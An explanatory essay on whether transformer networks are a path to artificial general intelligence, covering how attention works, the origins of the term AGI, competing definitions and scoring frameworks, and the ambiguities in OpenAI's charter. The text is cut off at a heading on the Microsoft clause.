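# Are Transformers a Path to Artificial General Intelligence, and What Does the Term Mean?

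## Transformers and the term AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with broad ability at about human level. The term dates from the late 1990s, and researchers have disagreed since then about what would count as AGI. The disagreement was fairly academic until large language models, the networks behind products such as ChatGPT, proved able to translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems with a single set of trained parameters.

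Most leading AI models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research for policymakers, traces today's most advanced models back to it. Asking whether transformers are a path to AGI therefore means asking whether the AI industry's main approach can achieve the goal that several of its largest companies have set themselves. But "transformer", "path" and "AGI" each have several meanings in this debate, so people can disagree for a long time before noticing that they are using the words differently.

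### How a transformer works

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers by passing them through layers of simple units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, which are called weights. Before a network can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together and gave each token a vector of 512 numbers. It also added a pattern to each vector to encode the token's position, since otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same input.

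Most earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning they took in one token at a time and carried a running summary forward. Training was slow because the network could not start on token 500 until it had finished token 499. Information from an early word also had to persist through hundreds of updates to affect a late one. Vaswani and colleagues dropped the running summary and let each position draw directly on other positions through a mechanism called attention.

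The announcement of the design, Google Research's *Transformer* (2017), illustrated the need for attention with the word "bank", whose meaning depends on whether the rest of the sentence mentions a river or a road. Take the sentence "After crossing the river, I arrived at the bank". At every position the network multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices and gets three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. The query at "bank" encodes what sort of information would be useful there, each key encodes what sort of information its position has to offer, and each value holds the information itself. The network then compares the query with every key by taking a dot product (multiply matching entries, add the results), divides by the square root of the key's length, and applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is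 the weighted sum of the values. For all positions at once:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the stacked queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let the keys have length 4, so that the divisor is 2, let the query at "bank" be (2, 1, 0, 1), and leave out all but three of the words:

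| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| arrived | (0, 1, 3, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The weighted sum of the values is about (0.79, 0.12). If the first entry stands for "waterside" and the second for "finance", the vector for "bank" began evenly split and now leans heavily towards the waterside. Replacing "river" with "road", which has key (0, 1, 0, 1) and value (0, 0), gives (0.29, 0.29), which is still evenly split. In a real model, training finds the matrices that produce these numbers, and single entries rarely have such a clear meaning.

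The original transformer ran eight of these comparisons side by side in each attention step, each with its own matrices so that it could pick up different relationships. A small network then processed each position separately. These two steps make up a layer, and each layer's output vectors go into the next. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six layers to read the source sentence and six more, each with an extra attention step, to write the translation. After the last layer, a final step converts a vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, and each run is called a forward pass.

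When a transformer generates text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, which is why the river came first in the example. No position has access to the token after it, so in training a passage of a thousand tokens supplies about a thousand prediction exercises, and the hardware can work on all of them at the same time. For each exercise, the training software compares the predicted probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight chips. Developers now run this stage of training for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

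Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told the journalist George Musser that learning to guess the next word must teach a network much more than grammar, because good guesses also require a great deal of knowledge about the world (*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, 2026). Prediction is only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may reflect what human raters prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program runs. The common remark that these models "only predict the next word" is accurate about the form of their output but out of date as a description of their training, since the later stages reward success at a task, whether or not the text resembles anything a person wrote.

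Two features of transformers often come up in arguments about AGI: their weights normally stay fixed after training, and their context, the text they are given to work from, has a limited length. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note that many current systems learn only during training or "in context", meaning from the text in front of them. The length of the context matters because attention compares positions in pairs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, from up to a million for a thousand tokens to up to a hundred million for ten thousand. Vaswani and colleagues already suggested restricting attention to a neighbourhood for very long inputs, though information would then take more steps to travel between distant words. Text that falls outside the context has no influence on the output unless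 other software stores it and puts it back.

### Three meanings of "transformer-based"

In the narrowest sense, a transformer is a network that performs one forward pass. Its number of layers is fixed, so it performs the same number of sequential steps on a hard question as on an easy one. This is also the design's main advantage, because it makes transformers faster to train than recurrent networks, which take more sequential steps as the text gets longer.

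Writing a chain of thought removes the fixed limit on how many steps a model can compute in sequence, without changing its weights. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so a later pass can build on the result of an earlier one, and a chain of a thousand tokens means a thousand passes in sequence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until someone grinds it. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line. A model with one listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked each against the clues and favoured coffee. The extra steps don't guarantee a better answer, because chains of thought can also stray from the problem or repeat themselves.

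The products people use are larger still. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with web access and other software. The software around a model, called its harness, can give it tools, save its notes, and run it in a loop where it acts and then receives the results. The harness can greatly affect performance. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this test with the testers' standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

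An argument about the limits of the forward pass may therefore not apply to the whole system. For example, a bare transformer cannot remember yesterday's conversation, but a system that saves notes to a file and loads them the next morning can. Whether saved notes amount to learning is a separate and harder question. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake, because a high score for a model with a search engine and a calculator is little evidence of what the network could do without them.

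Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and nobody deploys the bare model. They concede that this makes the same model "more intelligent" in a better harness, which is awkward, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Including tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a test meant to measure its memory for historical events measures its ability to search instead. At a minimum, they want the people who provide the human comparison to have the same tools.

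That seems right for judging a product, but it makes the transformer itself harder to judge, because the more the other software contributes, the less a success shows about the transformer. This is a fairly small problem for the ARC-AGI-3 result, since the adapter, as described, supplied no answers and only kept the model's own earlier reasoning available. A success would show much less about the transformer if the harness contained a solver written for the test.

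### Three meanings of "path"

The most ambitious claim is that scaling alone will produce AGI, using the same design with more computing power, data and weights. Developers no longer rely on scaling in this strict sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements used to come largely from bigger models and bigger initial training runs, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use. Someone who believes in scaling can reply that reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought can also be scaled up, and that the underlying network is still a transformer. That reply is fair, but it broadens the claim beyond making models and initial training runs bigger.

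A more modest claim is that the transformer will be one part of the eventual system, alongside other parts that handle what it does poorly. The idea of combining approaches is much older than the transformer. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2007 book that made the term known, Pennachin and Goertzel favoured an "integrative" approach that drew on several schools of AI. They also warned that simply connecting modules from different schools would not work, because the modules would represent knowledge in incompatible ways, and that a successful system would need one common framework. Today's language models with tools closely resemble the kind of system they warned against. Text may now serve as the common framework, since a language model can read what a search engine or a program returns and write the next instruction in text as well.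 It is much less clear whether text is rich enough for this in every domain, such as physical movement.

On the remaining reading, transformers lead to AGI indirectly, because systems built on them do the research that discovers a better design. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), the earliest known paper to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence", already discussed AI systems that work as engineers on their own improvement, and connected the idea with Vernor Vinge's "technological singularity". Gubrud assumed that the systems would first reach human level in general knowledge and reasoning. The present-day claim doesn't require this, since a system that was excellent at AI research and poor at most other things would be enough. The transformer could then be the path to AGI even if no transformer ever qualified as AGI.

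Evidence against one of these claims can be nearly irrelevant to the others. If somebody proved that no transformer, however large, could acquire some ability that AGI requires, then scaling alone could not produce AGI. The component view could still be right if another part of the system could supply that ability, and the research view could still be right unless AI research itself required it.

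### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term AGI in a 1997 paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. The paper is mainly about how self-replicating factories could set off an arms race, and it discusses AGI as a second technology with similar effects. Gubrud meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take a human's place in essentially "any phase of industrial or military operations", such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be conscious or resemble the brain.

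Burnell and colleagues quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it read like a description of a mind. Gubrud was concerned about what happens when factories and armies no longer need people to run them.

The phrase didn't catch on, and others later came up with it independently. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities and needed a less controversial title than "Real AI". Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues date the suggestion to 2001.) Goertzel didn't love it but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI" was already in use, but its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a rude name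 for a chess program as strong as Deep Blue, and philosophers used "strong AI" for a separate thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The book appeared under Legg's title, with a 2007 date. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

The editors wanted a contrast with "narrow AI", meaning programs that are each good at one thing, such as chess, medical diagnosis or algebra. Pennachin and Goertzel describe general intelligence as the field's original aim, which most researchers had given up because it proved so difficult. They say that working on it had gained a reputation a bit like that of building perpetual motion machines. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about thinking machines risked being taken for "a nutcase".

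Goertzel and Pennachin did not think that "general" meant unlimited. Goertzel concedes that every real system will handle some kinds of problem better than others, and the two had already made the same observation about people. Most humans estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but do much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation. Their chapter is firmer that only a learning system can achieve intelligence, preferably one that learns on its own and builds on its earlier experience. A network with fixed weights does not obviously meet this requirement.

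### Three families of definition

The two origins already pull apart. Gubrud's definition turns mostly on whether a machine can take over human work, while Pennachin and Goertzel put their weight on variety and on learning to solve new kinds of problem. Most current definitions belong to one of three families:

- Definitions by human abilities count a system as AGI when it matches people across the range of what human minds can do; a 2025 proposal that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) discusses sets the bar at a well-educated adult.
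- Definitions by economic work count a system as AGI when it can do most of the jobs that people do for pay, as in the OpenAI charter's phrase about "most economically valuable work", which Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote as an example of a definition that suits its owner.
- Definitions by efficiency of learning count a system as AGI when it picks up unfamiliar skills about as readily as people do, on the ground, which the researcher François Chollet has pressed hardest, that enough training data can buy skill without intelligence.

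Popular definitions often mix them. *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, requires human-level ability "to learn, reason, and apply knowledge" and acknowledges that no test for it is universally accepted.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which family of definitions is used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used a finer division of five families, plus a position of giving no yes-or-no answer. The paper applied each to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on a profile of mental abilities, on learning, or on a ladder of capability levels, and under the economic definitions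 it could not be settled without data on how much labour the systems had replaced. One person did all the scoring and the systems have improved a great deal since, so the particular verdicts shouldn't carry much weight. But the families still measure different quantities, so a better measurement of one won't settle a dispute about another.

Across all three families, how able a system is and how general it is are separate dimensions. Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. A Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris built this distinction into a grid in 2023. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the team's definitions of performance, the depth of a system's abilities compared with humans at a given task, and generality, the range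 of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, performs very well but lacks generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives its label in the grid as "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the grid offers only two values for generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out their alternative, five levels based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. Their objection is a good one, but a finer scale still requires choosing how well a system must do a task for it to count. A system that does as well as a typical adult on ninety tasks out of a hundred and as well as an expert on twenty is very general by the typical adult's standard and rather narrow by the expert's. Agüera y Arcas uses a low standard and concludes that AGI arrived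 with the language models of 2023. He told Musser that many people who now use the term have something superhuman in mind.

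## Scoring AI systems against human abilities

To measure AI systems against a definition based on human abilities, researchers need to choose the tasks, the people to compare with and a rule for combining the results. Google DeepMind and a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety have both done much of this work, but they made different choices. So far, only Hendrycks's group has published numerical scores for real systems.

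### Levels of AGI

The grid of performance against generality comes from Levels of AGI, a framework that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Position* after reviewing nine earlier definitions. They concluded that a definition should concern what a system can do, whatever the mechanism, so an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do. The definition should cover cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help, but physical tasks are optional. A system that could do the work should qualify even if nobody has deployed it. The test tasks should resemble things people value, which may exclude the tasks that are easiest to score automatically.

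Above a baseline of "No AI", the framework has five levels:

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
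| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" until a later revision, which is why AlphaGo has the older label. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at some things and poor at a few others. "Skilled" means that the comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill, which for writing in English means adults who are literate and fluent in English.

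In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they classed the models overall as "Emerging AGI". They also listed the same models in the narrow column of their table, as Competent at those few tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports only the narrow placement, which makes the verdict sound harsher than it was.

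The levels also show how far apart other definitions of AGI are. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas's view, that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, at level 1, and OpenAI's standard, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, at level 4. Most of the other definitions they reviewed fit best at level 2.

The framework deliberately omits a list of tasks. It also doesn't fix the share of tasks a system must pass, beyond suggesting that it should be very high but probably below 100%. Suppose a system matches the median skilled adult on 85 tasks out of 100. It is a Competent AGI if the required share is 80% but still an Emerging one if the share is 90%, and further testing would not determine which level applies.

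This also makes the framework hard to apply to newer models. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the AI writer Benjamin Todd notes that even the 2025 revision rates current systems as Emerging. But the revision kept a passage dated September 2023 and a list of systems from that year, so its rating is weak evidence about models released since. Hendrycks's group later gave GPT-5 full marks in mathematics, one of the two weaknesses that held the 2023 models back.

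### DeepMind's ten faculties

In 2026 Burnell and colleagues, including Morris, supplied part of what was missing by dividing cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and suppressing a wrong impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

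In their procedure, testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks are kept private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party checks them. Then a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten scores with no total.

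Nobody has published such a profile for a real system. Burnell and colleagues show three profiles, all hypothetical. They found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and launched a hackathon on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, to get the missing tests built.

One of the hypothetical systems scores above the human median on all ten faculties, a standard that most people in the sample would fail. Half the sample falls below the median on any one faculty, so if the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above it on all ten. The true share would be larger, because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

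### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its tasks are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests. The theory grew out of factor analysis, in which researchers give many people many tests, look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and infer a shared ability behind each group. The resulting hierarchy has general intelligence, or *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

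The group adapted ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each a maximum of 10 points and described tasks for each:

| Ability | The kind of task involved | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
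| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
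| Auditory processing | Decide whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out text or do simple sums quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

For GPT-5 the sum is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. Ten of the thirty points it gained over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because the tested version could not take in images or sounds. That is progress towards a broader system, but of a different kind from the seven points gained in reasoning. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an essay on the same results, lists image support, audio support, a longer context and better mathematics as the main improvements. It describes visual processing and continual learning as the hardest remaining problems, and treats both as solvable.

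The scores involve a fair amount of judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and leave the grading to people, who may use the best tests available at the time. They accept that different graders could arrive at different totals. The definition can therefore outlast any particular benchmark, but a difference of two or three points between models shouldn't carry much weight.

The 57% score is also old. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Earlier that year, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 in a good harness would score higher, especially on memory, but would not reach 100% on every ability. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.4, and there is no comparable score for the leading models of late 2026.

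### One zero among ten

Adding up the points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% with a zero for memory storage and still be badly impaired by a form of amnesia. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. That analogy fits poorly with a sum, because an engine missing an essential part can lose far more than 10% of its power.

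Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the sum with a family of averages that penalise unevenness to different degrees. If $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$ as a percentage, the average with exponent $p$ is

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. With $p=-1$ it is the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more. For a system with two abilities, scored 90 and 10, the three averages are 50, 30 and 18.

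GPT-5's geometric mean is zero, because a product that includes a zero is zero whatever the other nine numbers are. Since that throws away nearly all the information, Fourati averages $M_p$ over the whole range from $p=-1$ to $p=1$:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}M_p\,dp$$

(AUC stands for "area under the curve".) The published results are:

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
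| Ordinary average ($p=1$) | 27 | 58 |
| $p=0.5$ | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean ($p=0$) | 0 | 16 |
| $p=-0.5$ | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean ($p=-1$) | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 7 | 24 |

The 58 reflects an earlier total for GPT-5. The 16 should be 0, but Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive floor to stop the formula from breaking down. The geometric mean depends heavily on the floor chosen. On the 57-point profile, it is about 15 with a floor of one millionth of full marks and about 31 with a floor of one thousandth. The area score depends much less on the floor, and is about 22 with a true zero.

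Small improvements to a score near zero can greatly raise the geometric mean. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54. Even a memory score of 1% would lift the geometric mean to about 39, so most of the gain would depend on whether a grader gave the model 1% or 0%.

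I think the objection to simple addition is correct, but that doesn't show that this alternative is strict to the right degree. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would get 90 from the ordinary average and about 36 from the area score. If the missing ability is forming new memories, the first seems too generous and the second may be too harsh, and we can't settle which is better by mathematics alone. Fourati points out that GPT-5's area score of 24 is closer than its average of 58 to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, where it scored between about 10% and 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, because percentages on two different tests have no common scale, and harder puzzles would have lowered the ARC-AGI-2 results without any change to the model.

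Another problem is that a geometric mean depends partly on how finely testers divide the abilities, because each added division creates another chance of a zero. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning includes a zero for "adaptation", a card-sorting exercise worth one point in a hundred. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean would cut the reasoning score to about 5%. If testers applied the same rule at every stage, a tone-deaf adult could score zero for musical judgment, and therefore zero for hearing and zero overall.

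Fourati doesn't claim that one number can capture general intelligence, and recommends reporting an ordinary average alongside the stricter ones. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise recommend publishing the full profile with the total, but in practice people quote the 57% total.

### Weights, borrowed tests and missing abilities

Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. People learn knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics at school, so somebody could reasonably merge them into one ability, which would lower GPT-5's score to 47%. Dropping speed would raise it to 60%. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the abilities equally to favour breadth, and that other weightings could be reasonable. That is a fair answer for a score that tracks progress over time. It is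 less satisfying for a claim such as "57% of the way to AGI", which readers could easily draw from the score but which the score can't support.

However, a system with full marks in every ability scores 100% under any weights and any of the averages above. The standard for a full score is therefore much firmer than any measure of how far a system is from meeting it.

A harder objection is that many psychological tests might not be valid for computers, as Morris and colleagues had warned. Asking someone to memorise ten words is a useful test because many studies have linked such scores to how people manage in other situations, and researchers would have to establish those links afresh for machines. For example, the positive correlations between human abilities may not hold for machines. In people, a high mark in mathematics is some evidence of a decent memory, but GPT-5 got 10 for mathematics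 and 0 for memory storage.

Hendrycks's group can answer part of this objection because they test all ten abilities separately, so they don't have to infer a model's memory from its mathematics results. They also recommend rephrasing questions, in case a model has trained on the originals, and treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. But they can't claim to have measured *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes an AI debate about "general intelligence" that has mostly ignored the meaning psychologists had already given the term. In psychology, *g* is a pattern in the scores of many people, so the sum of one machine's scores is a different quantity, even when the categories come from the same theory.

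Researchers also disagree about what counts as having an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that cover up weaknesses, such as loading an entire codebase into the context because the model can't remember it, or searching the web because its recall is unreliable. They argue that such workarounds are inefficient and fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated experience. But the line between an ability and a workaround is hard to draw. Writing out a chain of thought gets around the fixed depth of a model's forward pass, and few people would deduct marks for that, just as few would penalize a person for using scrap paper. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, so the two groups could give different memory scores to a product that keeps good notes.

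Some abilities may be missing from any such list. Todd suspects that even a score of 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing skills are hard to turn into a benchmark. Burnell and colleagues don't treat creativity as a separate faculty, because judging whether a new idea is good is so subjective, but they do test some of its components. They also leave out a system's tendencies, such as how willing it is to take risks. A reader of the AI Frontiers essay argued that a group of agents could score 95% on every faculty and still fail because they coordinate badly.

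Morris and colleagues sensibly reply that testers can keep looking for tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, until the remaining failures are too odd to matter. AGI would then be a status that a system holds until somebody finds a serious counterexample. But a machine compared with humans still gets no credit for abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues give the example of perception by LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light.

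### Which humans?

"Human level" can mean very different things depending on which humans are used for comparison. Suppose ten adults in a hundred can program, and a system programs better than five of those ten. The system is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, but it is better than 95 of the hundred adults overall. Levels of AGI, DeepMind's 2023 framework, would use the first figure and rate the system Competent at programming. DeepMind's 2026 framework would come much closer to the second, because its comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they have the skill. A company could therefore announce "human-level programming" years earlier under the 2026 framework than under the 2023 one.

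Todd prefers to compare AI with skilled people, since employers don't hire at random. That is a good reason if the question is whether AI can replace workers, but a weaker one if the question is whether a machine has the general abilities of an ordinary person, who is unskilled at nearly everything.

The term "well-educated adult" is similarly ambiguous. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% means mastering every tested area, and that a college degree would not be enough. Very few people would qualify. A professor who was born deaf could lose up to 12 points, ten for auditory processing and two for auditory working memory, yet nobody would doubt the professor's general intelligence. So a perfect score is stronger evidence that a system is AGI than a lower score is evidence that it is not.

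Human scores depend on the test conditions as well as on who is tested. One of Todd's readers objected that human ability varies by orders of magnitude with the time and tools allowed, and gave the example of a mathematician working with nothing, with pencil and paper, or with mathematical software. Giving people and machines the same tools, as Burnell and colleagues want, makes the comparison fair, but the result may still depend on which tools are chosen.

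### Whether one sentence can define AGI

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no single-sentence definition of AGI picks out a definite property. "Human-level intelligence" fails because people differ so much and there is no standard set of tasks or resources on which to compare them. "Able to solve any problem" is impossible if taken literally, since mathematicians have proved that no program can solve certain problems, such as deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. If the definition leaves those problems out, its meaning depends entirely on which problems it permits. "Able to learn anything" conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible pattern in the data, so a method that is better than average on some patterns must be worse on others.

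Under Majumdar's alternative, a system is AGI only relative to four choices: a family of tasks, a distribution that sets how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. The system must then meet nine conditions, including succeeding on a large enough share of tasks, learning new ones within the budget and coping with small changes to the tasks.

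The proof that AGI is relative in this sense uses any system that does better on one task than on another. If the pass mark is set between its two scores, the system passes when the distribution contains only the first task and fails when it contains only the second. This result is nearly true by definition, and nobody proposes to test AGI on a single task. In practice, though, anyone free to choose the weights can lower a system's average to its score on its worst task, which is zero for GPT-5 on Hendrycks's list.

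Majumdar also makes the stronger claim that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI, but the proof doesn't establish this. The proof adds more of a task that the system fails, and it has to add enough to push the failure rate over the permitted limit. If the limit is 5% and the system currently fails 1% of tasks, slightly more than 4% of the mix has to change. A small change is therefore enough only when the system is already close to the limit.

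The "human-level" part of the argument is persuasive against slogans and much less so against the proposals above, which supply many of the missing details:

| | Levels of AGI | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Most cognitive tasks, with no list | Described for ten abilities | Ten faculties, with many tests still to build |
| Comparison | Adults with the relevant skill | A well-educated adult with mastery of every area | A representative sample of adults with upper secondary education |
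| Combining rule | Level reached on most tasks | Sum with equal weights | None; a profile |
| Tools | Left open | Some uses count as workarounds | Built-in tools allowed, with the same tools for people |

By this standard, Hendrycks and colleagues have the most complete definition, and its opening sentence is only a label for the tasks that follow. Its main gap is that it sets no general limit on the computing power or money a system may spend. It awards ten points for speed on simple tasks, but a model that needed $1,000 to answer a question as well as a person could still get full marks for the answer.

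## AGI in a contract and in law

The parties to a contract have to settle the borderline cases of a definition of AGI if one of them loses a licence on the day AGI arrives, whereas researchers can leave those cases open for decades. OpenAI and Microsoft made such a contract in 2019 and revised it several times until April 2026, when they announced terms that seem to make AGI irrelevant to the payments between them. Lawmakers have faced the same problem of definition more recently, and most have avoided it.

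### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns something employers can observe, and it doesn't require consciousness or any resemblance to the brain. However, most of its terms can be interpreted in more than one way.

*Highly autonomous* excludes a tool that a person must direct at every step, but it doesn't specify how much direction is too much. Suppose a system keeps a company's accounts for a year without help, and an accountant then signs them because the law requires a human signature. The bookkeeping was highly autonomous, but the service as a whole still needed a person.

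"Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. If 60 of an economy's 100 workers do physical work for $40,000 a year and the other 40 do desk work for $80,000, desk work makes up 40% of the jobs and 57% of the wages. A system that outperforms people at all desk work but no physical work would then be AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to jobs.

*Economically valuable* is harder still, because AI changes the value of work. If the system does all the desk work at a tenth of the old price, and the amount of work stays the same, spending on desk work falls from $3.2 million to $320,000, which is about 12% of the new total. Measured at current prices, the system would go from doing most of the valuable work to doing a small part of it, only because it made desk work cheaper. Anyone applying the definition would have to fix a base year for prices and decide whether to count unpaid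 work, such as bringing up one's own children, which is valuable but earns no wage.

*Outperform humans* doesn't specify which humans or at what cost. A system that drafts better contracts than any lawyer at ten times the price outperforms lawyers in one sense, though few clients would hire it. The plural *systems* also means that a hundred narrow programs, each better than people at one occupation, could meet the definition by together covering most of the economy, even though none of them is general.

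Aguilera Briones gave economic definitions of this kind a middling mark on all five of the paper's criteria: testability, required breadth, clarity about autonomy, precision about the standard of comparison, and stability over time. Those marks seem about right. The charter's wording clearly excludes a chess program, but two careful people could disagree about whether another system meets it.

The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To apply this, OpenAI would have to judge a rival's values and forecast an event that it might not recognise when it happened. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI.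 A licence worth billions of dollars needs a firmer definition than a mission statement does.

### The Microsoft clause

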